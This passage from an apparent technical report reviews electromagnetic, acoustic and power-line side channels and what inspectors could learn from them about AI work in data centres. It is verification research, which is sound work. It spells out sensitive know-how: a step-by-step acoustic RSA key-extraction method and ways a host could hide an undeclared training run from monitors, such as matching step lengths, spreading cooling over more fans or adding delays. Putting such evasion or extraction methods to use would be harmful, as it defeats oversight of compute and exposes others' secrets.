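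In 2026 much of the new work concerned electronic voting. Teodoro, Vieira and Queiroz (2026), in *Pre-Characterization of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Leakage Using Publicly Available Information*, used the public training version of Brazil's voting interface to predict its leakage before recording any. Isaluski, Teodoro and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Frame Rate Estimation in Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks on Public Systems*, used public information to estimate the frame rate with less computation.

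In *Coordinated Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks for Voter-Ballot Linking*, Hyeda, Cardoso and colleagues (2026) then displayed that interface on ordinary monitors and read it through a masonry wall as live video. They used a household television antenna and free software, and found a usable frequency in about ten seconds. The antenna was only about 45 cm from the screen. They reported no error rate and have not yet tested a real voting machine.

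The equipment has become cheap and much easier to use, but the published distances have grown little since van Eck's 50 m. An eavesdropper can realistically read a modern screen from the next room, but doing it from across a street takes a leaky cable, a good antenna and some luck.

### What carries over to a server hall

By reading a screen, an inspector can answer the fourth of the four questions, about content, but only for what is on the screen. The inspector also learns that the display is switched on, but not how much computing is going on behind it, or what kind, unless the screen happens to show a list of jobs. AI servers normally run without monitors, and the engineers who supervise them can sit in another building. A host with something to hide could switch off the few consoles in the hall or have them display a false list.

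The gain from averaging might be more useful than the pictures. Training repeats an update cycle, and a model answering requests repeats similar operations for each piece of output. But these cycles are slower than a screen's and much less regular. If a training step takes two seconds, 10,000 repetitions take more than five and a half hours, compared with under three minutes for a screen at 60 pictures a second.

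Irregular timing does more damage. If the start of each repetition varies randomly around its expected time, with a standard deviation of σ seconds, averaging multiplies a component of frequency f by

e^(−2π²f²σ²)

When the timing varies by one millisecond, averaging leaves a 10 Hz component almost intact and keeps 82% of the strength of a 100 Hz component, but only a few billionths of a 1,000 Hz component. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the pattern of AI work extends up to about 20 kHz, so averaging whole training steps would recover the slow rhythm and destroy most of the detail. An inspector could recover more by lining up and averaging shorter pieces, such as the nearly identical layers of a large model, if the signal is strong enough to show where each one begins.

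Averaging can expose what is on a screen because the secret content repeats. In training, the data changes at every step, so averaging tends to remove it and leave the rhythm of the computation, which is what an inspector wants. That may reassure the host somewhat. Inference is riskier because the model's parameters stay the same between requests, so averaging could, at least in principle, build up information about them.

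A hall full of servers might hide one small job well but one very large job badly. GPUs working on the same training run go through its slow cycle together, so their combined signal at a distant sensor can grow in proportion to their number, whereas the combined signal from unrelated machines grows only with the square root of their number.

Kuhn and Anderson thought that signals from processors were mostly too brief to exploit unless the listener could make the processor repeat them or knew the system and its software in detail. An inspector could demand those details and then search for the whole pattern produced by a known sequence of instructions, even when noise hides the signal from each one.

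Television licensing offers a partial precedent. Some countries fund broadcasting through a fee on receivers, and their inspectors have long located sets by the tuner's emissions, which equipment can detect 30 to 50 m away. As tuners changed, Kuhn considered whether inspectors could instead match a set's emissions to the programme being broadcast. Inspectors would know the programme, but each of the four sets drew it at a different line rate, and their clocks were only loosely tied to the broadcast. Kuhn concluded that such an automatic detector was difficult to envisage. An inspector can likewise learn from a declared AI job what the computer should be doing, but not what signal a particular server will give off while doing it.

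Access to the equipment would solve part of this. Van Eck designed a test for owners to check their own terminals, which took the timing from a pickup beside the terminal, so nobody had to guess the rate. An inspector could ask for a similar timing signal from the servers, though the host would control its source.

An inspector may also need much less information than a picture of the screen. According to Hyeda and colleagues, Dutch researchers showed in 2007 that a voting machine's radio signals could reveal a voter's choice even without a reconstruction of the screen. Telling training from inference is likewise a choice between a few known alternatives, provided the host is not disguising one as the other.

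Kuhn and Anderson suggested that programs display a few lines of dots encoding their licence numbers, so that a "software detector van" could count copies while driving through a business district. Declared AI jobs could carry a similar marker, such as a distinctive rhythm in their power use, which would let an inspector check that a sensor works and that a declared job is running. The marker would not help find undeclared jobs, because their operators would leave it out.

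## Sound from processors, fans and cooling plant

Rhythmic changes in a computer's power use also produce sound, because some parts vibrate as the current through them changes. Close to a processor, the most informative sound comes from its voltage regulator. Fans usually drown out that sound across a server room, and the cooling plant tends to be the loudest source outside the building.

In open air, sound weakens by 20 dB for every tenfold increase in distance, much as a radio wave does, but the air also absorbs some of it. At 35 kHz, well above human hearing, absorption removes roughly another decibel per metre, so 100 m of air removes about 100 dB on top of the loss from spreading. At 20 Hz, absorption removes almost nothing over a kilometre. Only low-pitched sound therefore gets as far as the fence, and it can carry far less information per second than high-pitched sound.

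### Coil whine

Many computers give off a faint, high-pitched tone that people call coil whine, although capacitors often cause it. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2013), in *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis*, looked for its source in an old desktop PC by chilling the capacitors on the main circuit board one at a time with freezing spray. Only one capacitor clearly changed the sound when chilled. It was part of the voltage regulator that feeds the processor, and it had a bulging top, a common sign of age. Older machines generally gave more useful sound. The researchers also put a sheet of cork, which blocks sound but not radio waves, in front of the microphone. The signal almost disappeared, so the microphone had mostly been picking up sound rather than electrical interference.

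A processor's power draw can change by many watts from one kind of instruction to another. Genkin and colleagues suspect that this alters the regulator's switching and therefore the vibration. On six laptops from five manufacturers, they could tell whether the processor was multiplying, reading from memory or asleep. On an older laptop, they could also distinguish a loop of 20,000 additions from one of 50,000.

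The test programs were short, and each repeated one operation. Ordinary microphones pick up sound up to about 20 kHz and specialised ones up to a few hundred kilohertz, while a processor takes billions of steps a second. Microphones therefore can't follow single instructions, but they can pick up the rhythm of repeated work.

### From a sound to a secret key

Cold War testers listened to moving parts such as keys and relays. Genkin and colleagues later recovered an entire encryption key from the whine of a laptop's power circuits, which are not designed to move.

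The key was for RSA, an encryption method whose public key contains a number n, the product of two secret prime numbers p and q. Anyone who learns q can calculate p and decrypt every message encrypted with that public key. The laptops ran GnuPG, a free encryption program, using keys whose p and q each had 2,048 binary digits.

The attack finds q one digit at a time, starting from the left. For each digit, the attacker sends the laptop a specially chosen number to decrypt. The number starts with the digits of q that the attacker already knows, continues with a 0, and has only 1s after that. GnuPG divides it by q and keeps the remainder. If the next digit of q is 1, the chosen number is smaller than q and stays as it is. If the next digit is 0, the chosen number is larger than q, and the remainder is a shorter number with no obvious pattern. (In practice the attacker adds n to the chosen number.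 This leaves the remainder unchanged but makes the number long enough for GnuPG to bother dividing.)

Suppose that q is 181, or 10110101 in binary. The first digit is always 1. To find the second, the attacker sends 10111111, which is 191. Dividing by 181 leaves a remainder of 10, a much shorter number, so the second digit is 0. For the third digit, the attacker sends 10011111, which is 159. This is less than 181, so the division leaves it unchanged, and the third digit is 1.

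The attacker can't see the remainder, but GnuPG uses it in 2,048 multiplications during the decryption. To multiply long numbers, GnuPG splits them in half and works with the difference between the halves. In a long row of 1s the halves are the same, so the difference is zero, and the program skips steps for zeros. A number without a pattern produces few zeros, so the program skips fewer steps. One multiplication is far too fast for a microphone to pick up, but the effect recurs many thousands of times and changes the pitch of the whine for hundreds of milliseconds.

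The attacker decides whether each digit is 0 or 1 by comparing the spectrum of its recording with typical spectra from recent digits. After a wrong decision, all the following digits seem to be the same. A random prime would hardly ever contain such a run, so the attacker can recognize the mistake and go back to retry. Half the digits of q are enough, because a known algebraic method supplies the others.

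The attack took about an hour on a ThinkPad T61 in an ordinary office, or one digit every three and a half seconds. It worked with a mobile phone 30 cm from some laptops, and with a sensitive laboratory microphone about 1 m away. Putting that microphone in a $40 plastic dish increased the range to 4 m. The longer distances were for laptops whose useful sound lay between 15 and 22 kHz, low enough for a larger and more sensitive microphone. These are successful cases, mostly on old ThinkPads, and signal quality varied greatly between machines. The attacker also needed the laptop to decrypt more than a thousand chosen messages. An email plug-in made this possible by decrypting incoming mail automatically while the user's passphrase was in memory.

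The sound was hard to mask. Most everyday noise lies below 10 kHz, so a filter removes it. Running a second program at the same time moved the useful signal from 35–38 kHz down to 32–35 kHz, where it is easier to record. Metal enclosures that block radio waves need air vents, and the vents let sound out. *Acoustic cryptanalysis*, a web page about the early stages of the research, suggests that strong enough noise across all frequencies would hide the signal, though it might bother people working nearby.

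GnuPG's developers released modified versions of the software when the paper came out. One effective defence is to multiply each message by a random number before decrypting it and remove the effect afterwards, so that the sender no longer controls the number being decrypted. After the change, a listener could still tell from a laptop's whine which of several keys it was using. Soundproofing alone would not have stopped the attack, because the same method worked on small voltage changes in a laptop's metal case, which an attacker could measure by touching it with a bare hand.

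An RSA key is much smaller than an AI model. At one bit every three and a half seconds, copying a model of a trillion bits (125 gigabytes) would take about 110,000 years, even if someone found a way to make its parameters audible. Sound could more realistically reveal what kind of work a machine is doing, because the work repeats and an inspector needs only a few bits to identify it.

Genkin and colleagues suggested that a hacked device with a microphone could attack nearby machines in a server room, but they didn't try it. Fan noise degraded their laptop recordings, so they had to wait for the fan to stop, but the fans in an air-cooled server hall run constantly. An inspector who can get a microphone within a metre of a GPU can probably also clip a probe to its power cable, and the current gives the same information more directly.

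### Fan noise in a shared server room

Fan noise itself can be informative. Islam, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Some Like It Loud*, used it to estimate when other customers of a data centre were drawing a lot of power. In a shared data centre, each customer rents space and power for its own servers, and the operator often sells about 20% more power than it can deliver, because customers rarely all need their maximum at once. A malicious customer could cause an overload by raising its own consumption when everyone else's is high. It can't read the other customers' meters, but it can hide microphones on its own racks. (The supply voltage offers another clue, as Islam and Ren (2018) found in *Ohm's Law in Data Centers*.)

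Nearly all the electricity that a server uses becomes heat, and the fans have to blow it out. The airflow they need is roughly proportional to the server's power, and the fan speed is proportional to the airflow. The noise rises much faster. Acoustic theory gives the approximate rule

noise energy ∝ (power)⁵

In a quiet laboratory, four Dell servers followed a similar power law with an exponent of 6.8, so using 10% more electrical power nearly doubles the noise energy.

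The effect was much weaker in a working server room. The air conditioners were so loud that raising the power of a rack of 20 servers from 2.8 to 4 kW made almost no difference to the total noise. Air-conditioner blowers turn more slowly than server fans, so their noise is lower in pitch. When the researchers filtered out everything below 200 Hz, the same rise in power increased the noise energy by a factor of about 1.7. The laboratory curve predicts a factor of 11, so most of the remaining sound was unrelated to the change in load.

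Distance caused another problem. A small rack next to the microphone can sound louder than a big one across the room. Islam and colleagues used four microphones and a method that needs no map of the room, called non-negative matrix factorisation. It treats the recordings as

Y ≈ BZ + constant background

where Y is the noise energy at each microphone in each 10-second interval, Z is the energy given off by each of a few unknown sources, and B describes how strongly each source reaches each microphone. A computer adjusts B and Z until they reproduce the last 12 hours of recordings as closely as possible. Neither may contain negative numbers, because one source's noise energy can't cancel another's. Racks that get louder and quieter together end up as one source.

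The method can't determine how powerful each source is, since a quiet source nearby and a loud one far away can produce the same recording. The researchers therefore rescaled the signal from each source to the same average before adding the signals up. That was enough for an attacker who only wanted to know when most of the neighbours were busier than usual, but an inspector who wanted a figure in kilowatts would have to calibrate the microphones against known loads.

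The attacker caught 54% of the opportunities to cause an overload, and 48% of its attempts came at the right time. Opportunities existed only 6.7% of the time, so random guesses would have been right about one time in fifteen. For an inspector, though, this would be a poor result, because more than half of all alarms would be false. The test was also fairly easy, because there were only three neighbours, two of which were loudspeakers playing recordings of servers, and most of the other machines in the room were idle. The rates are for a simulated year, which the researchers made by cutting up and shuffling one day of recordings. They put the useful range at a few metres, or a little over 10 m at best, so a large hall would need many microphones.

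Fan noise also lags behind the load. When the combined power of the four Dell servers jumped from 230 to 845 watts, their fans took about a minute to respond. As a rough model, suppose that the fans smooth out changes in power with a time constant τ of 60 seconds. A variation that repeats every T seconds then keeps a fraction

1/√(1 + (2πτ/T)²)

of its size. A 10-minute cycle keeps 85%, but a two-second training step keeps only half a percent. The fans therefore give an inspector a fair idea of how much the servers are doing, and remove most of the fast rhythm that separates training from other work.

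The relationship between power and fan speed also depends on the manufacturer's software. After a sudden rise in power, the Dell fans sped up far more than necessary and then slowed down, while fans in Supermicro servers sped up gradually. A host could remove this relationship by running every fan at full speed, but this wastes a lot of energy and an inspector would notice.

A host might also object to the microphones because they could record conversations between staff. Islam and colleagues took 8,000 samples a second, the same rate as an ordinary telephone line. An inspector could agree to a much lower rate but would lose the higher-pitched fan noise.

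### What neighbours can hear

Outside the building, the servers are usually inaudible, and the noise comes from cooling equipment, transformers and generators. Most published measurements were made because neighbours complained, so they deal with how loud the noise is and seldom with what can be inferred from it about the computers.

A data centre's noise can be hard to separate from its surroundings. For Nelson Acoustical's *Great Oaks Monitoring Update* (2025), one of the more careful recent surveys, consultants recorded noise over several days in Prince William County, Virginia. They described the data centre's contribution as broadband low-frequency noise embedded in traffic noise, and could not isolate it. The night-time results also included a 90 Hz tone labelled "VRE", presumably from the Virginia Railway Express, a commuter railway. Someone looking for a machine's hum could easily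 have attributed that tone to the data centre.

In 2026, people living near AI data centres complained of infrasound (sound below about 20 Hz, too low for most people to hear). Tom's Hardware's *Data centers face increasing infrasound complaints from neighboring communities* quotes a social media post from May that attributes the infrasound to on-site cooling systems and gas turbines. BGR's *How Far Away Can You Hear AI Data Centers?* finds too little evidence to settle whether it harms people. An inspector would care more about whether the sound is present and what produces it than about its health effects.

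Ordinary noise records are a poor guide to low-frequency sound. Linn Valley's *Noise & Infrasound*, a page on a local government website, warns that a meter can understate low frequencies if it uses only A-weighting, the standard adjustment that imitates human hearing. At 20 Hz, A-weighting lowers the reading by about 50 dB. A site could therefore have a strong low tone that barely affects the figure in a noise complaint. An inspector would need unweighted recordings and the full spectrum.

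### Reading a reactor from its cooling tower

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee have tested much more thoroughly whether sound can reveal what a plant is doing. They used the High Flux Isotope Reactor, an 85-megawatt research reactor. A data centre that draws 85 megawatts must remove about as much heat, so the comparison is reasonable.

*The local seismoacoustic wavefield of a research nuclear reactor* (Marcillo, Maceira and colleagues, 2020) reports on 60 days of sound and ground vibration recorded at a single station inside the reactor's fence. The total recorded energy closely tracked the reactor's cycle of about 25 days at full power and then a shutdown. When the reactor reached 90% of full power, a tone appeared at about 21.4 Hz, along with several of its multiples. The likely source was the fans on the cooling tower.

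Cárdenas, Takazawa and colleagues (2023), in *An Assessment of Persistent Acoustic Monitoring of a Nuclear Reactor*, placed smartphones in weatherproof boxes 69, 101 and 914 m from the cooling tower and recorded four reactor cycles. Overall loudness generally followed the reactor's power at 69 m but was much less reliable further away. The recordings at 914 m had extra noise below about 11 Hz, possibly from wind. Comparing recordings made just before each start-up with recordings at full power showed which frequencies to look for. The total energy at 21.4 Hz and its multiples followed the reactor's power much better than overall loudness did, even at 914 m.

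This is the best evidence that an inspector could monitor a large plant from outside its fence with cheap equipment. The phones took only 800 samples a second, too few to record intelligible speech, so a host would have less to fear from them than from microphones in the server room. But the researchers had the operator's logs and knew when the reactor was on, which made it easier to find the right frequencies.

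The recordings also show that fan noise does not always follow reactor power. After one shutdown, the fans kept running at full strength for about 10 minutes. In another cycle, the sound dipped while the reactor was at full power, at about the time the operators logged a tripped fan. They then shut the reactor down, and about 20 minutes later the sound rose to its maximum, probably because they were investigating the fan problem. An inspector who had only the sound might have concluded that the reactor had restarted.

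Telling on from off was still much easier than estimating the power. A later study by the same laboratory classified the reactor's state using a year of sound and vibration data from 50 m away. According to the Seismological Society of America's *Nuclear Reactor Power Levels Can Be Monitored Using Seismic, Acoustic Data* (2022), the classifier recognised on and off with 98% accuracy, but transitions between the two and different power levels with only about 66%. The power levels were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%, according to *Monitoring Operational States of a Nuclear Reactor Using Seismo-Acoustic Signatures* (Chai, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022), so even a perfect classifier would have given only a coarse figure. One signal that appeared when the reactor was off came from a noisy pump and disappeared when the operators replaced the pump, so ordinary maintenance can make a reference recording out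 of date.

A data centre would be harder to monitor by sound than the reactor in some respects. The reactor has one cooling tower with four large fans, while a big data centre may have hundreds of smaller ones. If they all turn at slightly different speeds, their tones blur into a broad hum like the one in Virginia. Data centres also rarely stop, whereas the reactor shuts down for days or weeks between cycles, which makes it possible to record the site's other sounds alone.

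An inspector with the host's cooperation could overcome some of these problems by asking for a test. Chai, Maceira and Marcillo (2021), in *Seismo-acoustic Characteristics of HFIR Cooling Tower Fans and Pumps*, had the reactor's operators run each fan by itself at different speeds. Each fan gave off more energy at higher speeds and had its own set of frequencies at each speed. The ground vibration from two fans together was the sum of their separate vibrations, so an inspector could predict combinations without testing them all. However, the same fan at the same speed produced quite different readings at sensors in different places, so an inspector who moved a sensor would have to repeat the test.

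A simpler approach is to look for change. *The Seismoacoustic Detection Of Operational Events Around A Small Nuclear Reactor* (Marcillo and Chai, 2019) presents a method that learns the normal spectrum of a site and flags statistical departures from it. At a data centre, such a method might flag a change when the host added cooling equipment or restarted a hall it had declared closed, but the inspector would still have to find the cause.

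### What liquid cooling leaves

In many of the densest AI servers, liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries heat away, so the servers need far fewer fans. This removes most of the sound that Islam and colleagues used. It may also make coil whine easier to record, since there is less fan noise to cover it, though the pipes and plates might muffle it.

The heat still has to leave the building, and in many systems the liquid passes it on, directly or through a second loop, to dry coolers on the roof or beside the building. These are essentially large radiators with fans. *TM 5-805-4/AFJMAN 32-1090*, a US military manual on noise control, describes the noise of a similar machine, the air-cooled condenser, as almost entirely fan noise, mostly at low frequencies. Liquid cooling therefore quietens the server room much more than the site. A few designs avoid outdoor fans as well.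 One type of cooling tower draws in air with jets of high-pressure water, and a data centre next to a river or a district heating network may be able to send its heat there instead.

Pumps remain in all of these systems. At Oak Ridge, Chai and colleagues detected each of the cooling tower's three pumps at all 24 vibration sensors, up to 120 m away. They could also roughly locate a pump by comparing vibration strength at different sensors. But the pumps mostly produced a broad band of vibration between 5 and 50 Hz, without the clear tones of the fans, so they would be harder to pick out near a busy road. The sensors were also in the ground close to the tower, and a host can put pumps on rubber mounts to reduce the vibration.

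### Weather and machines that run regardless

Outdoor fans speed up in hot weather as well as when the computers produce more heat. Suppose a dry cooler receives liquid at 45 °C. On a 15 °C night the air is 30 degrees cooler than the liquid, but on a 35 °C afternoon it is only 10 degrees cooler, so the fans have to move about three times as much air to remove the same heat. If noise energy rises with the fifth power of airflow, it goes up by a factor of 243, or 24 dB. Doubling the computing load at a constant air temperature would add only 15 dB. Real coolers don't follow this rule exactly, but an inspector who ignored the temperature could easily mistake the effect of a heatwave for a large training run.

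A thermometer would help with that, but not with the host's choice of how many fans to use. Twenty fans at half speed move as much air as ten at full speed. By the same rule, each half-speed fan gives off 1/32 of the noise energy of a full-speed one, so the twenty together are 12 dB quieter than the ten. A host could therefore hide a sixteenfold increase in noise energy by spreading the cooling over twice as many fans.

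Other machines on the site follow the computing load only loosely or not at all:

| Machine | How its sound depends on computing load |
|---|---|
| Dry cooler or cooling tower | Rises with load, but also with air temperature and the way the host runs the fans |
| Coolant pump | Changes only if the host varies the pump's speed |
| Transformer | Hums at twice the mains frequency (120 Hz in the US). The core's hum is nearly constant, while the windings' hum rises with current |
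| Backup generator | Runs during power cuts and tests, whatever the servers are doing |
| Gas turbine that powers the site | Usually keeps a fixed speed, though its exhaust and combustion noise can rise with output |

Transformer hum shows that a site has electrical power, but not that the site is using any. Rising hum from the windings would be better evidence of use, but the core hums at the same main frequency and can mask it. Every other transformer on the same grid also hums at that frequency, so a recording made near a substation would provide little evidence about the data centre next door.

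Sound heard outside a large facility can help establish whether it is running, and roughly how hard. A power meter would measure the load much better, but installing one requires the host's permission. A microphone is more useful where the inspector can't get in, or as a check on a meter that the host might have tampered with. Silence is weaker evidence than noise, because traffic can drown out a small hall and a larger one might release its heat into a river instead of through fans.

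Sound at this distance seldom reveals what kind of work the computers are doing. A long training run tends to keep the load steady for weeks, apart from interruptions, while a service that answers people's questions is often busiest during the day. But the cooling fans at both sites would get louder in the warmer afternoon. Even if an inspector corrected for temperature and found a steady load, they could not rule out that the host was running a public service and filling its quiet hours with training.

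## Signals carried out of a building on its power wiring

A server's fans can take a minute to respond to a change in its load, but the current in its power cable responds within a fraction of a second. A sensor on the wiring can therefore track the load changes that repeat every two seconds during a training run, which are mostly absent from the fan noise because the fans respond too slowly. NSA testers found that rotor cipher machines leaked information along the power line in much the same way. The power supplies of modern computers add a second signal at far higher frequencies.

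### Two signals on one cable

A wall socket supplies alternating current, at 60 cycles a second in the US, but a computer's chips need a steady low voltage. A server's power supply converts one to the other in stages. One stage, the power factor correction circuit, makes the current the server draws follow the smooth wave of the mains voltage. When the chips need more power, the peaks of that current get higher.

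The slow signal is a change in the height of the 60 Hz current wave, which is a form of amplitude modulation. If a server's load rises and falls once every two seconds, the wave's height does too, and weak sidebands appear in the current's spectrum at 59.5 and 60.5 Hz.

The correction circuit creates the fast signal. It shapes the current by switching on and off, typically 40,000 to 100,000 times a second, and each switch leaves a small ripple in the current. The ripple gets stronger as the server draws more power, and the resistance of the building's wiring turns it into a matching ripple in the voltage.

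Measuring the current requires access to the cable that feeds the machine. The voltage ripple reaches every socket on the same circuit, so a sensor can detect it from several rooms away, but the sensor also picks up signals from everything else on that circuit.

### What one socket reveals

Clark, Mustafa and colleagues (2013), in *Current Events*, measured the current a laptop drew while loading web pages. They built a 0.1-ohm resistor into an ordinary wall outlet and recorded the voltage across it 250,000 times a second. They loaded the front pages of 51 websites about 90 times each on each of two similar MacBooks. An idle MacBook drew 8 watts with its screen off, and a fully busy processor or graphics chip added 11 watts, so loading a page could change the power draw enough to leave a pattern.

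The researchers used half of the recordings to train a separate program to recognise each page's spectrum. On the other half, the programs recognised 99% of the page loads, and 99% of the labels they gave were correct. Encrypting the traffic made no difference, and neither did playing music or running a word processor in the background.

The useful information was at frequencies too low for the filters in the power supplies to remove. Cutting the sampling rate from 250,000 to 7,800 samples per second made the results only about 9% worse. A cheap device inside a wall outlet could sample at the lower rate.

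The method failed on hardware or operating systems that were not in the training data. Programs trained on either a MacBook or a Lenovo laptop running Windows never scored above 10% on the other, but training on both brought the results back to 98%. On a single desktop PC, programs trained under Windows recognised almost nothing under Linux. An inspector would therefore need reference recordings for each combination of hardware and software, and the host chooses the software.

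Changes in timing also defeated the method. When the laptop loaded Google through Tor, an anonymity network that adds unpredictable delays, the program recognised the page in 2 of 91 attempts. A host could add delays to its own jobs, though this would slow them.

Clark and colleagues also tested 441 pages that the programs had not been trained on and reported a false-positive rate of 1.6%. If that is the rate for each of the 51 programs, an unfamiliar page would receive about 0.8 wrong labels on average. That would be a serious problem for an inspector, who has to expect jobs that are not on any list.

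Enev, Gupta and colleagues (2011), in *Televisions, Video Privacy, and Powerline Electromagnetic Interference*, used the fast signal instead. The load on a television's power supply changes with the picture, which shifts the frequency or strength of its switching noise. The researchers played the first hour of 20 films on eight televisions, with a sensor plugged into the same wiring but not between the television and the socket. In other tests, they picked up strong signals several hundred feet along the wiring from the source.

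The researchers then took 15-minute extracts and searched for the best match among the 20 hours of recordings. If the best match wasn't clearly better than the runner-up, the program gave no answer. For one Panasonic model, the program named the right film 96% of the time in the laboratory and gave no answer for the rest. In three homes, with other appliances running, it was right 92% of the time and wrong 2%. The home recordings came from one television and the references from another of the same model, so differences between individual sets of this model did little to reduce accuracy.

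The results depended on how much each television's power consumption changed. A 42-inch Sharp, whose consumption varied by 24 watts during a test video, gave a clear signal. Two 32-inch Sharps varied by only 1 watt, and their signals were nearly unreadable. AI chips are much more like the 42-inch model, since their power can change several-fold within one training step.

Enev and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict a television's noise from the film alone. With an hour of recording, it identified the right film out of five 74% of the time. This suggests that an inspector could partly replace a reference recording of a declared job with a description of it, at least on hardware the inspector has already studied. But there were only five candidate films, and the researchers had first removed the five with the least repeatable signals.

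A personal computer and a laptop also produced stronger noise when they ran demanding test programs. The researchers didn't try to identify the programs.

### Reading other customers' load from shared voltage

Islam and Ren wanted to find out how much power other customers in a shared data centre were using, without access to their cables. The other customers' current lowered the voltage at one's own socket by only a few thousandths of a volt, while the supply voltage varied by as much as 5 volts, so measuring that drop is a poor way to estimate their power use.

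The ripple avoids this problem because the supply's own variations are far from 70 kHz, so a filter that keeps only the frequencies around the ripple removes almost all of them. Islam and Ren tested the idea for 12 hours on 13 Dell servers, divided among three ordinary customers and one attacker. Different models of power supply switched at different rates, about 63, 66 and 70 kHz, so they could follow each of the three customers separately. The ripple's strength correlated with each customer's actual power at 0.98, 0.97 and 0.90.

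The attacker caught 64% of the moments when it could cause an overload, and half of its attempts were well timed. An earlier attack using microphones caught 54%, with about the same share of mistimed attempts, in a somewhat different set-up. The bigger improvement was in speed, since the ripple shows a change within about a second.

The ripple is a better guide to how a load changes over time than to how large it is. When the researchers raised the power of one server from roughly 70 to 120 watts, the energy of its ripple increased by only a few per cent. One customer's servers also produced a much weaker ripple than another's at similar power. As with microphones, estimating the load in kilowatts requires calibration, here for each model of power supply and again whenever the host replaces power supplies.

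Large data centres use three-phase power, with racks connected to different pairs of the three live wires. Islam and Ren give an equation for the ripple on each pair and state that an attacker can solve the three equations for the load on each pair. But the equations add up to zero, so they give only the differences between the loads. The method could still work if the power supplies switch at slightly different rates, because each supply's ripple is twice as strong on its own pair of wires as on the other two pairs.

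A switch to direct-current distribution in data centres may eliminate this signal. Islam and Ren list the switch as a possible defence, because the servers would no longer need their own correction circuits. Some operators are now moving to high-voltage direct current to supply denser racks.

### From the socket to the feeder cable

A sensor further upstream covers more machines and sees each of them less clearly. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe the wiring of a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs in five buildings. Their figures give an idea of what a sensor at each level would have behind it:

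| Place of the sensor | GPUs behind it | What it would record |
|---|---|---|
| Rack inlet | 36 | The rack's load in detail, plus switching ripple |
| Distribution panel (up to 197.5 kW) | 100 to 140 | The sum of a few racks, plus ripple |
| Main switchboard (about 3 MW) | About 1,400 | The sum of many racks and some cooling equipment |
| Building's feeder cable (about 30 MW) | About 17,000 | The building's total load, with little or no ripple |

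The ripple probably doesn't travel far. Enev and colleagues found that an isolating transformer stopped the noise, as did some uninterruptible power supplies, the battery units that keep computers running during a power cut. A data centre's power normally passes through at least one transformer, so an inspector who wants to measure the ripple should ask for a sensor at the distribution panel. Changes in the load that last a second or more pass easily through a transformer.

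Cooling also complicates measurements at the switchboard. Meta's planners set aside about a tenth of each switchboard's power for cooling and other mechanical equipment, which draws more in hot weather. This draw changes slowly, so it interferes more with estimates of the total load than with the search for a rhythm.

### Ten thousand GPUs, in and out of step

Whether a sensor on the feeder cable picks up a rhythm depends on whether the machines' power draws fluctuate in step. Suppose the power draw of each of N machines fluctuates around its average by a typical amount s. The total fluctuates by N × s if the machines are in step, but only by √N × s if they fluctuate independently, because one machine's rise often coincides with another's fall.

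*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) provides numbers for an example. It estimates that an Nvidia H100 GPU in a training run swings by 667 watts, measured on the grid's side of the power supply, and spends 80% of each cycle at the higher level. The typical deviation from the average is then 267 watts. For 10,000 GPUs, with an average load of about 6.4 megawatts:

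| | Typical fluctuation | Share of average load |
|---|---|---|
| Not synchronised | 27 kW | 0.4% |
| In step | 2.7 MW | 41% |

In the second case, the whole load jumps up and down by 6.7 megawatts in every cycle. The 667 watts is an estimate from the chip's ratings, and the power draw of a well-tuned training run would swing less.

By the same arithmetic, one GPU is hard to pick out among 10,000 unsynchronised ones. The other 9,999 together fluctuate about 100 times as much as it does, so its signal is 40 dB below theirs. The equivalent figure for the NSA's ten-machine rule was 9.5 dB. An inspector would have to line up 10,000 repetitions of the GPU's signal just to make it as strong as the rest, and no real job is likely to stay regular enough for that.

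A hidden training run is easier to find because its GPUs' power draw rises and falls in step. Among 10,000 GPUs, the total draw of 100 running in step fluctuates about as much as that of the other 9,900 running out of step. The 100 also fluctuate at a few precise frequencies, while the others' fluctuations are spread over many, so a spectrum might reveal an even smaller group.

Hiding the hundred inside a large declared training run would work better. Their swing would be about 1% of the declared run's, or 40 dB weaker. If the hidden run has a step of 2.01 seconds and the declared run one of 2.00, an inspector needs about 400 seconds of recording to separate the two frequencies, and the steps in both runs must be very regular. A host could remove this clue by matching the two step lengths.

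*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for the N rule on a small scale. It measured two kinds of AI training on up to 16 servers with four H100s each, and in both the typical fluctuation grew in direct proportion to the number of servers. With 16 servers training an image generator, total power moved between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. The readings came from the chips' own power counters, so they show what the machines did but not what a sensor on the cable would have recorded.

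The evidence for the √N rule is less direct. Vercellino and colleagues cite a study by Patel and others of AI work in cloud data centres. At peak demand, training left only about 3% of the available power unused, while inference left about 21%. Individual inference servers had high peaks too, so inference probably left more power unused because those peaks seldom coincided.

Ardestani and colleagues report that when one training job occupies most of a cluster, fluctuations in GPU power add up to substantial swings for the whole site. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains that the same step in load appears at the power distribution units, the substation and the grid connection. A Texas grid official has compared AI data centres to steel mills because their load changes so fast.

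Even GPUs in the same training run are a few milliseconds out of step. This hardly affects a power swing that lasts a second, but it removes the benefit of synchronisation at around 1,000 Hz. A feeder sensor can therefore pick up the length of a training step and perhaps its main phases, but not the finer pattern that distinguishes one kind of calculation from another.

The swing in load alone doesn't prove that the work is AI training, because large scientific simulations also alternate between calculating and exchanging data across thousands of machines. Training can also produce a steady load if the job overlaps its calculations with its communication.

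An outsider could also look for the power swing in the magnetic field around the feeder cable. If the cable carries 34.5 kilovolts, a common distribution voltage in the US, a swing of 6.7 megawatts changes the current in each of its three wires by about 110 amperes. The fields of the three wires largely cancel, and the remainder falls with the square of distance. With the wires 10 cm apart, the field changes by about 30 nanotesla at 10 m, which a good magnetometer can measure easily. At 100 m the change is 0.3 nanotesla, and the fields of other power lines would usually mask it.

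### How smoothing weakens the evidence

Grid operators and data-centre owners have good reasons to get rid of these swings. Ardestani and colleagues warn that they can threaten grid stability and may damage the site's own electrical equipment. Choukse and colleagues addressed the problem in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025). Later proposals include *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) and *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026), which uses a mix of energy stores.

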